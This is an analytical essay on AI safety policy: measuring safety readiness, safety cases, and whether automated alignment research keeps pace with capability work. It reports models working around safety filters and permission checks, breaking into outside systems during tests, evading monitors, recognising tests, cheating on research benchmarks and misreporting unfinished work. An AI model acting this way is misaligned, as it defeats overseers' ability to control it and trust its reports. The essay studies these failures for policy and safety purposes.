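Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, similarly distinguishes weak from strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Recursion is weak when a technology helps to produce more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped people make more iron. A strongly recursive technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which he believes has never happened. He supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI as a tool for AI research, partly because every leading company's safety strategy depends on using it that way.

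Casar's provision against AI that develops new AI "instead of humans" seems to target roughly the same point. Agreement on that line would be useful, although Casar also wants a ban on superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that drawing the line at a closed loop is far too late.

It is hard to decide when people have lost control, because a company can keep a human reviewer who understands almost nothing. Suppose ten people each spend 40 hours a week reviewing a research programme that makes 1,000 important decisions a week. They have 24 minutes for each decision. If the programme speeds up fivefold and the team doesn't grow, they have less than five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that people who have to approve everything an AI system does may become a rubber stamp. A law based on human control would need a minimum standard of review, such as time per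 decision or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A company that doubled its research speed would then have to hire more reviewers or give them better tools to keep meeting the standard.

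## Can safety readiness be measured?

Relative rules and safeguard gates both require someone to judge whether alignment methods, security and governance are good enough for the next generation of models. AI companies publish a lot of evidence about this, including test results, risk ratings and lists of goals, but none of it amounts to a numerical measure of readiness. A rule might work without such a measure if it were based on when a developer will need each safeguard and when that safeguard will work, but those dates would still have to come from the same evidence.

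### Security levels

Security comes closest to having an agreed scale. RAND defines five levels, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer can usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber institutions, such as intelligence services, in their standard operations |
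| 5 | The most capable of those institutions in their top-priority operations |

Level 4 security, which Anthropic recommends at its research threshold, assumes that a state is making an ordinary effort to steal AI systems. Once those systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, a rival government might well make stealing them a top priority, which calls for level 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) notes that RAND has called level 5 "currently not possible". RAND expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.

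Outsiders can check the lower levels fairly directly, by paying skilled people to attack the company. They can't hire a foreign intelligence service to do the same, so a level 4 rating relies mostly on inspecting the controls and judging whether they would hold. The scale also ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them. Going from 3 to 4 may be much harder than going from 2 to 3, and a company halfway through its list of improvements isn't necessarily halfway to the next level.

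Any rating based on a company's stated protections can also miss protections that aren't switched on. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, ran for about two weeks without blocking biological filters on an access path that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained this problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A speed or lead rule therefore has to count repair time from when a safeguard fails, not from when somebody finds out, which in this case changes the figure from 90 minutes to weeks.

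### Alignment tests and the misalignment rating

Alignment tests and monitoring measure how often a model does something its developer doesn't want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the company caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks during internal use. Very occasionally, the model also launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. In these cases, the model was trying to finish its task, not pursue a goal of its own. They made up less than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored, which is a low rate but still allows up to 100 cases per million.

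Tests are even less informative about behaviour rarer than this. If a model passes *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, since a model that failed that often would have a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Ten thousand clean tests can't rule out 300 failures per million tasks, and one successful act of sabotage might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action at a very low rate, because a model with that skill could misbehave without failing a test.

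Anthropic combines results like these with other evidence to rate misalignment risk, and the rating rose in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated the risk from Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, as very low and reported no new alignment concerns in Opus 5. The rating for Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report, and it kept that rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

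Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had raised the risk rating because it was less certain of its assessment. So the models hadn't become less aligned between July and August. Under a relative rule based on the rating, the change would still have counted as a fall in readiness. That seems like good policy to me, because safety that a company can no longer demonstrate is a poor reason to proceed.

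The labels are also coarse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". The error was harmless, but a rule based on the label would have produced different results depending on which section a regulator used.

Even counting incidents is difficult. Anthropic used AI agents to help search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, and on 30 July it announced that it had found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

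### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor, either a person or another AI system, can check it for signs of trouble. Evaluators can measure how well this works by giving a model a secret side task and counting how often the monitor notices. An outside evaluator could run the same test if given access to the model's full reasoning.

Monitoring results are harder to trust when a model can control what it writes. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight, but that finding is less reassuring when the model is unusually good at avoiding detection.

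Readiness can therefore fall even if a company's safety team does everything it planned. This exposes another flaw in the ratio rule, under which *v* ÷ *r* must not exceed 1. When readiness is falling, *r* is negative, so the ratio is negative and the rule isn't triggered. Checking whether *v* is greater than *r* avoids the problem.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It fits the definition of readiness better than a test score does because it can cover a specified level of capability. If competent reviewers accept a case for models up to a certain level, they have grounds to say that readiness extends to that level for the risks the case covers.

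*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument of this kind. It concludes that Anthropic's summer 2025 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could compare the company's reasoning with an outsider's.

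Safety cases can go out of date quickly, so a company with an excellent case for its current model may have none for the next. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an early case may rely heavily on a model being too weak to carry out serious sabotage. Once a model is strong enough, that argument fails, and the developer needs evidence about its restrictions, its monitoring and the model's tendency to deceive.

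Who reviews a safety argument matters as much as the argument itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. The policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the risk report, have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop the company from going ahead. Anthropic only has to use them when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

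Reviewers may not be good at finding mistakes, either. One way to test them would be to give them practice cases with deliberate flaws and count how many of the flaws they catch. Giving the same case to two separate teams would show how much the verdict depends on who reviews it.

### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets dated goals for security, protection against misuse, alignment and policy. The goals aren't binding, but the company publicly grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the record up to October.

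| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a study of extreme security practices | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
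| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as fulfilled by 8 July |
| Systematic alignment assessments and checks on training data | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on filters that outperform the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record by simple count, but a simple count gives an internal report on data storage the same weight as a programme of alignment tests. Work can also be marked "achieved" when it covers less than originally planned. The study of extreme security was supposed to include physical protection, but Anthropic put most of its effort into software prototypes.

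The goal that Anthropic completed early shows how hard it is to measure readiness by achievements. The company built an automated system for getting past its biological weapons filters and tested it on eight questions against three generations of filters. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human attack from the bug bounty, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty. Anthropic now has a much better way to find holes in its filters, but this doesn't show that fewer holes remain, and an attacker with a similar system could look for them too.

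The alignment goal ended less satisfactorily. Anthropic kept its constitution (the document describing how Claude should behave) up to date and made interpretability part of its assessments, but it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop them, but the Roadmap now has no alignment goal with a target date.

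Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, but its largest security goal is to finish "a strong majority" of its main security improvements by 1 July 2027. If it needs them in January, they will be six months late. It expects to have met most of its other goals by early 2027, but it also writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Outsiders can't tell how weak that link is, because Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version.

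### What governments can do

Anthropic's policy goals are mainly to publish documents. By 15 December 2026, it plans to propose how governments could support outside evaluators inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish options for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it hasn't. It could meet both deadlines without any government becoming more capable.

Counting laws is a little better, since anyone can check whether a law exists. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But a duty to publish a framework doesn't give an agency the staff to test a model or the power to stop its use. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth.

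A more useful measure would be what an agency can do about a model that worries it. That depends on whether the agency has the legal right to examine an unreleased model, whether it has staff who know how to test one, and how many days it would need to go from a warning to a binding order. An agency could time its response in a drill with an invented incident and publish the result. Its score could fall after a budget cut or an election, so an old result would be of little use.

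### Why the evidence doesn't add up to one number

Effective compute has a unit, at least roughly, so a developer can say that one model took nine times as much as another. Safety readiness has no comparable unit that would let a developer say alignment is nine times better than last year, or how many points of filter robustness would make up for a missing security level. A company could give each measure a weight and add them up, but the result would depend largely on the weights it chose.

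It is hard to measure how close a model is to even one dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer its policy required, and that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished the studies.

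Averaging scores can also hide a weakness that undermines other safeguards. Suppose a company scores 90 out of 100 each for alignment, monitoring and filters, but 30 for security. Its average is 75, but anyone who steals the model's weights can remove the filters and avoid the monitoring.

The weakest score doesn't always determine overall readiness, because some safeguards back each other up. If a model attempts sabotage in 10 percent of situations, and monitoring independently misses 10 percent of attempts, sabotage gets through in 1 percent of situations. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the model, it might miss every attempt, and the figure would rise to 10 percent. A fair assessment would therefore evaluate the safeguards against each threat together, allowing for shared weaknesses, and then identify the threat with the worst protection.

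Almost all of this evidence is weaker when models can tell they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning, according to Anthropic findings quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic and thezvi thought this wasn't yet distorting the results much.

A simple calculation shows what would happen if a misaligned model recognised the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. An aligned model always passes. A misaligned model passes 10 percent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but if it does, it behaves well and always passes.

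| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that a model is misaligned after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 9.2 percent |

A pass cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it was if the model never recognizes the test, but barely lowers it if the model recognizes the test 90 percent of the time. The company would see the same pass in either case, so its measured readiness could stay constant over several generations of models while the evidence behind it steadily weakened.

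### A ledger of dates

Safeguards as different as a security system and a government agency have no common unit of readiness, but an evaluator can compare them using dates. For each safeguard, the evaluator can record when the developer will need it and when it is expected to pass an agreed test. The difference, in months, is the safeguard's lead.

A hypothetical company plans to finish training a model on 1 March 2028, start using it for internal research on 1 May, and release it on 1 August. All the entries below are invented. In the last column, research runs at double speed from 1 January, so the company reaches each milestone in half the time, but the safeguards are still ready only on their original dates.

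| Safeguard | Needed | Expected to pass its test | Lead in months | Lead at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 security for the weights | 1 March | 1 June | −3 | −4 |
| Complete logs of AI development | 1 March | 1 January | +2 | +1 |
| Safety case for internal use, accepted by outside reviewers | 1 May | 1 April | +1 | −1 |
| Monitor that catches 99 percent of planted sabotage | 1 May | 1 March | +2 | 0 |
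| Government agency able to test and block the model | 1 May | 1 April | +1 | −1 |
| Misuse filters that withstand outside attacks | 1 August | 1 February | +6 | +2.5 |
| **Mean** | | | **+1.5** | **−0.4** |
| **Smallest** | | | **−3** | **−4** |

At the planned speed, the company's safety work is on average a month and a half ahead, but the company would still have a finished model for three months without adequate protection against theft. Getting the filters ready another six months earlier would raise the average to 2.5 months, but the weights would be just as easy to steal. To close that gap, the company has to finish the security work three months sooner or finish training three months later. If the rule required a minimum lead of six months, the company would have to make up nine months.

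At double speed, three safeguards are late instead of one, and the monitor is ready on the day the company needs it. This column assumes that faster research does not speed up safety work. If automation also sped up work on the safeguards, the leads would shrink less.

The expected dates also overstate readiness, because any of the safeguards could be late. Even if each of the six had a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, and delays were independent, the chance of all six being ready on time would be only about 53 percent (0.9⁶).

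### Is a speed multiple easier to check?

A ledger contains many forecasts, most of them written by the company. The date when it needs a safeguard depends on its training schedule and on what it expects the model to be able to do. An evaluator could record both in advance and compare them with what happened. Anthropic's record already includes one target that was pushed back by four and a half months and another that the company met almost three months early. With enough entries like these, an evaluator could estimate a company's usual delay and add it to new forecasts.

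Measurements of a speed multiple are uncertain too, although a single number looks simpler. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index put Mythos 5.1 at about 162.0 (95 percent confidence interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Opus 5 at 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), so the intervals mostly overlap. Anthropic concluded on 1 September that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had brought a one-off jump, but it saw no sustained doubling due to AI. It warned that its indicators lag and kept many of them out of the public report. About two months later, METR's estimate was close to double.

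A single successful attack can show that a safeguard isn't ready, while settling whether the true multiple is 1.9 or 2.1 would take months of data. The ledger needs far more checking overall, but outsiders can test its entries one at a time if somebody sets the passing standards beforehand. Anthropic has published such a standard for capability. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent on CoBench, a test based on problems its engineers have solved. Similar pass marks for safeguards would make the ledger much harder to manipulate.

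A missing row in the ledger is the mistake outsiders are least likely to catch. On 19 October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to its list of improvements, because both matter more as it builds its own data centres. A ledger copied from the earlier list would have omitted them, and its smallest lead could have looked healthy even if either area lagged. Evaluators therefore need the right to add rows, and a developer needs some lead in reserve for safeguards nobody has thought of yet.

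## Does automation speed up safety work as much as capability work?

In the ledger of dates, three safeguards were late when research doubled in speed because safety work continued at its old pace. That assumption about safety work may be too pessimistic. An AI system that writes training code for a company's next model can also write alignment tests or search the company's software for security holes. If automation speeds up both kinds of work equally, research could go twice as fast and the safeguards would still be ready in time, which would give a company a reason to raise its speed threshold.

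### The argument for moving the line

Alignment researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning engineering. *Automated AI R and D and AI Alignment* mentions writing and debugging complex code, using computing power and obtaining good training data. An agent that does this work well for a capability team should also do it well for a safety team. Amodei goes further and expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

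Safety research might gain more from automation than capability research does. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, which holds it back. Cheap AI workers help a lot in a field that is short of people. Capability research is often short of chips instead, since the only convincing test of a new way to train large models may be to train a large model.

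OpenAI put automated safety research at the centre of its plans in July 2023. Its "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the study by Wen and colleagues.

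Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capability research. In the other, which he had argued for in an earlier essay and called "AI for AI safety", people use AI they can already handle safely to get better at handling more capable AI. He worries most that the capability loop could accelerate sharply while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

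People who want to relax a research threshold can use this picture, but Carlsmith doesn't draw their conclusion. He thinks automating safety research is essential because companies may not slow down enough, and he still considers slowing down extremely important. Even automated researchers need time, and he regards a frantic attempt to do all the alignment work in the middle of an intelligence explosion as very dangerous. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.)

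Only a plain speed limit has to be revised when safety work speeds up, because a minimum-lead rule or a safeguard gate already accounts for that.

### How much of the work AI has to do

Let *f* be the share of a project's original working time that AI takes over, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does that part. The whole project then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

For example, if AI takes over half of a ten-week project and does that half ten times as fast, the AI needs half a week and people still need five weeks for their half. The project then takes 5.5 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

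| Share of the work automated | AI 3 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60 percent | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

If capability progress doubles in speed, a safety team using AI that works ten times as fast as people has to automate about 56 percent of its work to keep up. If the AI is only three times as fast, the share rises to 75 percent. These figures assume that the steps are done one after another and that the automated work is as good as the human work it replaces.

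Capability research has slow steps too, such as waiting for chips to finish an experiment. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms also had to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If AI does the automated work ten times as fast, tripling the speed of research on algorithms requires automating 74 percent of it. A safety team could therefore double its own speed by automating 56 percent of its work, well below the capability team's share.

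But doubling the speed of safety work is enough only if safety work was already keeping up with capability. In Case A of the worked example, capability advanced by one unit a year and readiness by half a unit. If automation doubles both rates, readiness's lead shrinks by one unit a year instead of half a unit, so a one-unit lead lasts one year instead of two. To keep pace with capability at its doubled rate, safety work would have to become four times as fast, which would require 83 percent automation.

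Checking the AI's results can cancel much of the speedup from automation. Suppose AI does 80 percent of a ten-week safety project and cuts the total time to 2.8 weeks, a speedup of 3.6. If people then need another 2.2 weeks to check the results, the project takes five weeks and the speedup falls to 2. A capability team often needs much less checking because it can run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

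### What automated researchers can already do

The best evidence so far comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
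| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
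| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and they repaired small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the results on a forum so they could build on each other's work.

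Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the new method closed:

(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest version of a problem. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They didn't let the agents train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

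The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, their best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke it.

Most of the methods were variations on published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer better responses to worse ones. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not do better. So these agents were good at the slow, repetitive work of trying a known approach in many forms, which is a large part of research but not all of it.

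### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

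The agents were also much cheaper than a human researcher. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

The comparison wasn't fair, though, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The agents could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each received a slightly random score, the best score would be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time, money and motivation, might also do better than the 28.

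In another test, 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction, which suggests the agents didn't need human guidance to find a good method. But people had already chosen the ten failures and carefully validated the benchmarks. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so people have to provide several good measures of a failure before agents can fix it. The time this takes limits the speedup, however fast the agents are.

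The study's last experiment is the most relevant to a company's next model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The result is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

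### Results that did not carry over

In an earlier study from April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a different problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model. Humans may be in the teacher's position with superhuman AI. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two people scored 0.23 after seven days. The agents scored 0.97 after working a combined 800 hours over five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

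This result came from a student model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then vanished in production. A company that had counted the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 as progress in safety readiness would have been badly misled. Chen and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tested their methods on larger models, but they didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that models usually go through before release.

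The quality of automated research is hard to judge more generally. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares machine learning papers written by AI agents with human submissions to ICLR, a leading conference. Papers by Anthropic's Claude Code received an average review score of 5.45, between the averages for rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). Because these scores barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones, they are weak evidence that a paper's findings are correct.

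### Why safety results are harder to check

Researchers can test an AI system's proposal for making models better at mathematics by training a model, but nobody can safely run the decisive test of a proposal for stopping a superintelligent system from betraying people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment therefore involves more tasks without clear criteria than capability work does, and that human judgement on these tasks is often systematically wrong.

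Their argument applies even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train it partly on human approval, so its remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might give a scheming test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 percent of the time.

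More research may not help much if all of it has the same weaknesses. Copies of one model share training data and habits of thought, so their errors tend to coincide. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* studies are worth only about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 studies are worth about nine independent ones, and 1,000 studies are worth about ten. A safety team could produce ten times as many papers and learn almost nothing more about whether its next model is safe.

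A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* compares the feedback available to capability and alignment research. Capability research eventually faces an objective test, such as revenue, and a company can try again after a failed experiment. Alignment research depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure might be permanent. If so, capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

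Carlsmith reasonably replies that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a strong record of judging. He adds that alignment researchers can inspect and manipulate their subjects far more freely than biologists or neuroscientists can, and that their experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as developing overall strategies and safety cases, where researchers have to rely mostly on argument.

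He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people check the rest. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data and see whether physicists who aren't string theorists can use the AI to reproduce them. Success would show that people can get reliable work from an AI in a field they can't judge directly. Companies also have a reason to solve this problem, because they want to sell AI that does reliable work in fields where quality is hard to measure.

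These replies give good reason to expect large speedups in some parts of safety research. They don't show that the slowest parts will speed up, and a safety case for a new model also needs those parts. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try so many methods because each test took about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, five agents would need about 60 days to test 150 methods, and extra researchers would help only if they had chips to use.

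### When the researcher may not be trustworthy

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents in the August study cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one reasoned. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved their code. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating, although one lucky resubmission reached the top three.

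This is mildly reassuring, but 2.4 percent is a minimum. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might miss the same things as the agents it checked. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

A model with hidden aims would be much more dangerous. It could sabotage research on detecting such aims, or withhold good ideas from that research while doing excellent capability work. Safety work would then slow down compared with capability work, and the company might not notice. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do expert alignment research may well not have hidden aims, and that researchers might detect them if they did. Failing that, people could still use such a system for work they can check thoroughly, though he calls this scary and would prefer to slow down.

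### Who gets the computing power

Even if automation could speed up safety work as much as capability work, a company might use it mostly for capabilities. When AI does the research instead of people, the company's priorities depend less on whom it has hired and mostly on how it divides its chips.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 400 capability researchers, and it acquires enough computing power to run AI agents equal to 10,000 more. If it assigns 5 percent of the agents to safety, its safety workforce grows sixfold, to the equivalent of 600 people, while its capability workforce grows almost 25-fold, to 9,900. Assigning 20 percent to safety would make both grow 21-fold. These numbers are invented, and more researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, but how a company divides its computing power clearly matters as much as the quality of the agents.

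OpenAI's promise of computing power to its superalignment team shows how easily a generous commitment can fail. A better commitment would state how much computing power safety work receives each month and let outsiders check the records. The figure would include the chips used to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

Some safety work would still lag. AI can help find flaws in software, and Amodei says the more than 18,000 security issues Anthropic recently fixed were typical of what AI is finding across the industry. But AI can't do as much to speed up the construction of a data centre or a vote in Congress. Because readiness is only as high as its weakest part, a company can't claim that its readiness is improving 3.6 times as fast when only its alignment experiments are.

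### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a small rule that favours safety work. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company may still use the model for security, alignment and other safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company could lengthen it.

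Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. On the assumptions used earlier for a 60-day wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 20-week cycle between model generations by 10 percent and a four-week cycle by 50 percent.

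The exemption gives safety teams a head start, but its size depends on how soon Anthropic clears the model for internal use. Suppose a new model would raise the speed of capability research from 2 to 2.5 times the normal rate. Each day that only safety teams can use it would delay capability research by half a day of normal progress. But nobody can use the model before it is cleared, so the delay up to that point would presumably happen even without the rule.

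| Length of the wait | Cleared at once | Cleared after 10 days | Cleared after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 2 days | None |
| 60 days | 30 days | 25 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 40 days | 30 days |

The table shows how much normal progress the rule holds back for each new model. If clearance takes two weeks or more, a 14-day wait has no effect. This is realistic, because Anthropic has already delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Counting the days from clearance instead of from the end of training would guarantee safety teams their head start.

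The head start is also risky because the exemption lets the company use a new model to work on safeguards meant to contain its successors during the first weeks, when the company knows least about the model. Clearance for internal use has to be stricter if the model will do safety research, because a mistake in that research could affect every later model.

### Can the two kinds of work be separated?

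The exemption works only if someone can tell safety work from capability work. Some cases are easy to classify. Making a model's weights harder to steal is security work, and finding a cheaper way to train a larger model is capability work. But several of the ten failures in the August study are also ordinary product defects. A model that invents fewer facts and doesn't cheat on coding tasks is safer, but also more useful and probably better at AI research. Carlsmith says techniques for supervising AI on hard tasks are central to capability research too.

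Whether the rule restricts safety work depends on its wording. Mathur describes a ban on research to improve the *capabilities* of future systems, while CNA describes one on research to further the *development* of upcoming models. When Claude Sonnet 5 created alignment training data for Claude Opus 4.8, it was doing alignment research but also helping to develop an upcoming model. CNA's version would seem to forbid this work, which Mathur's would allow.

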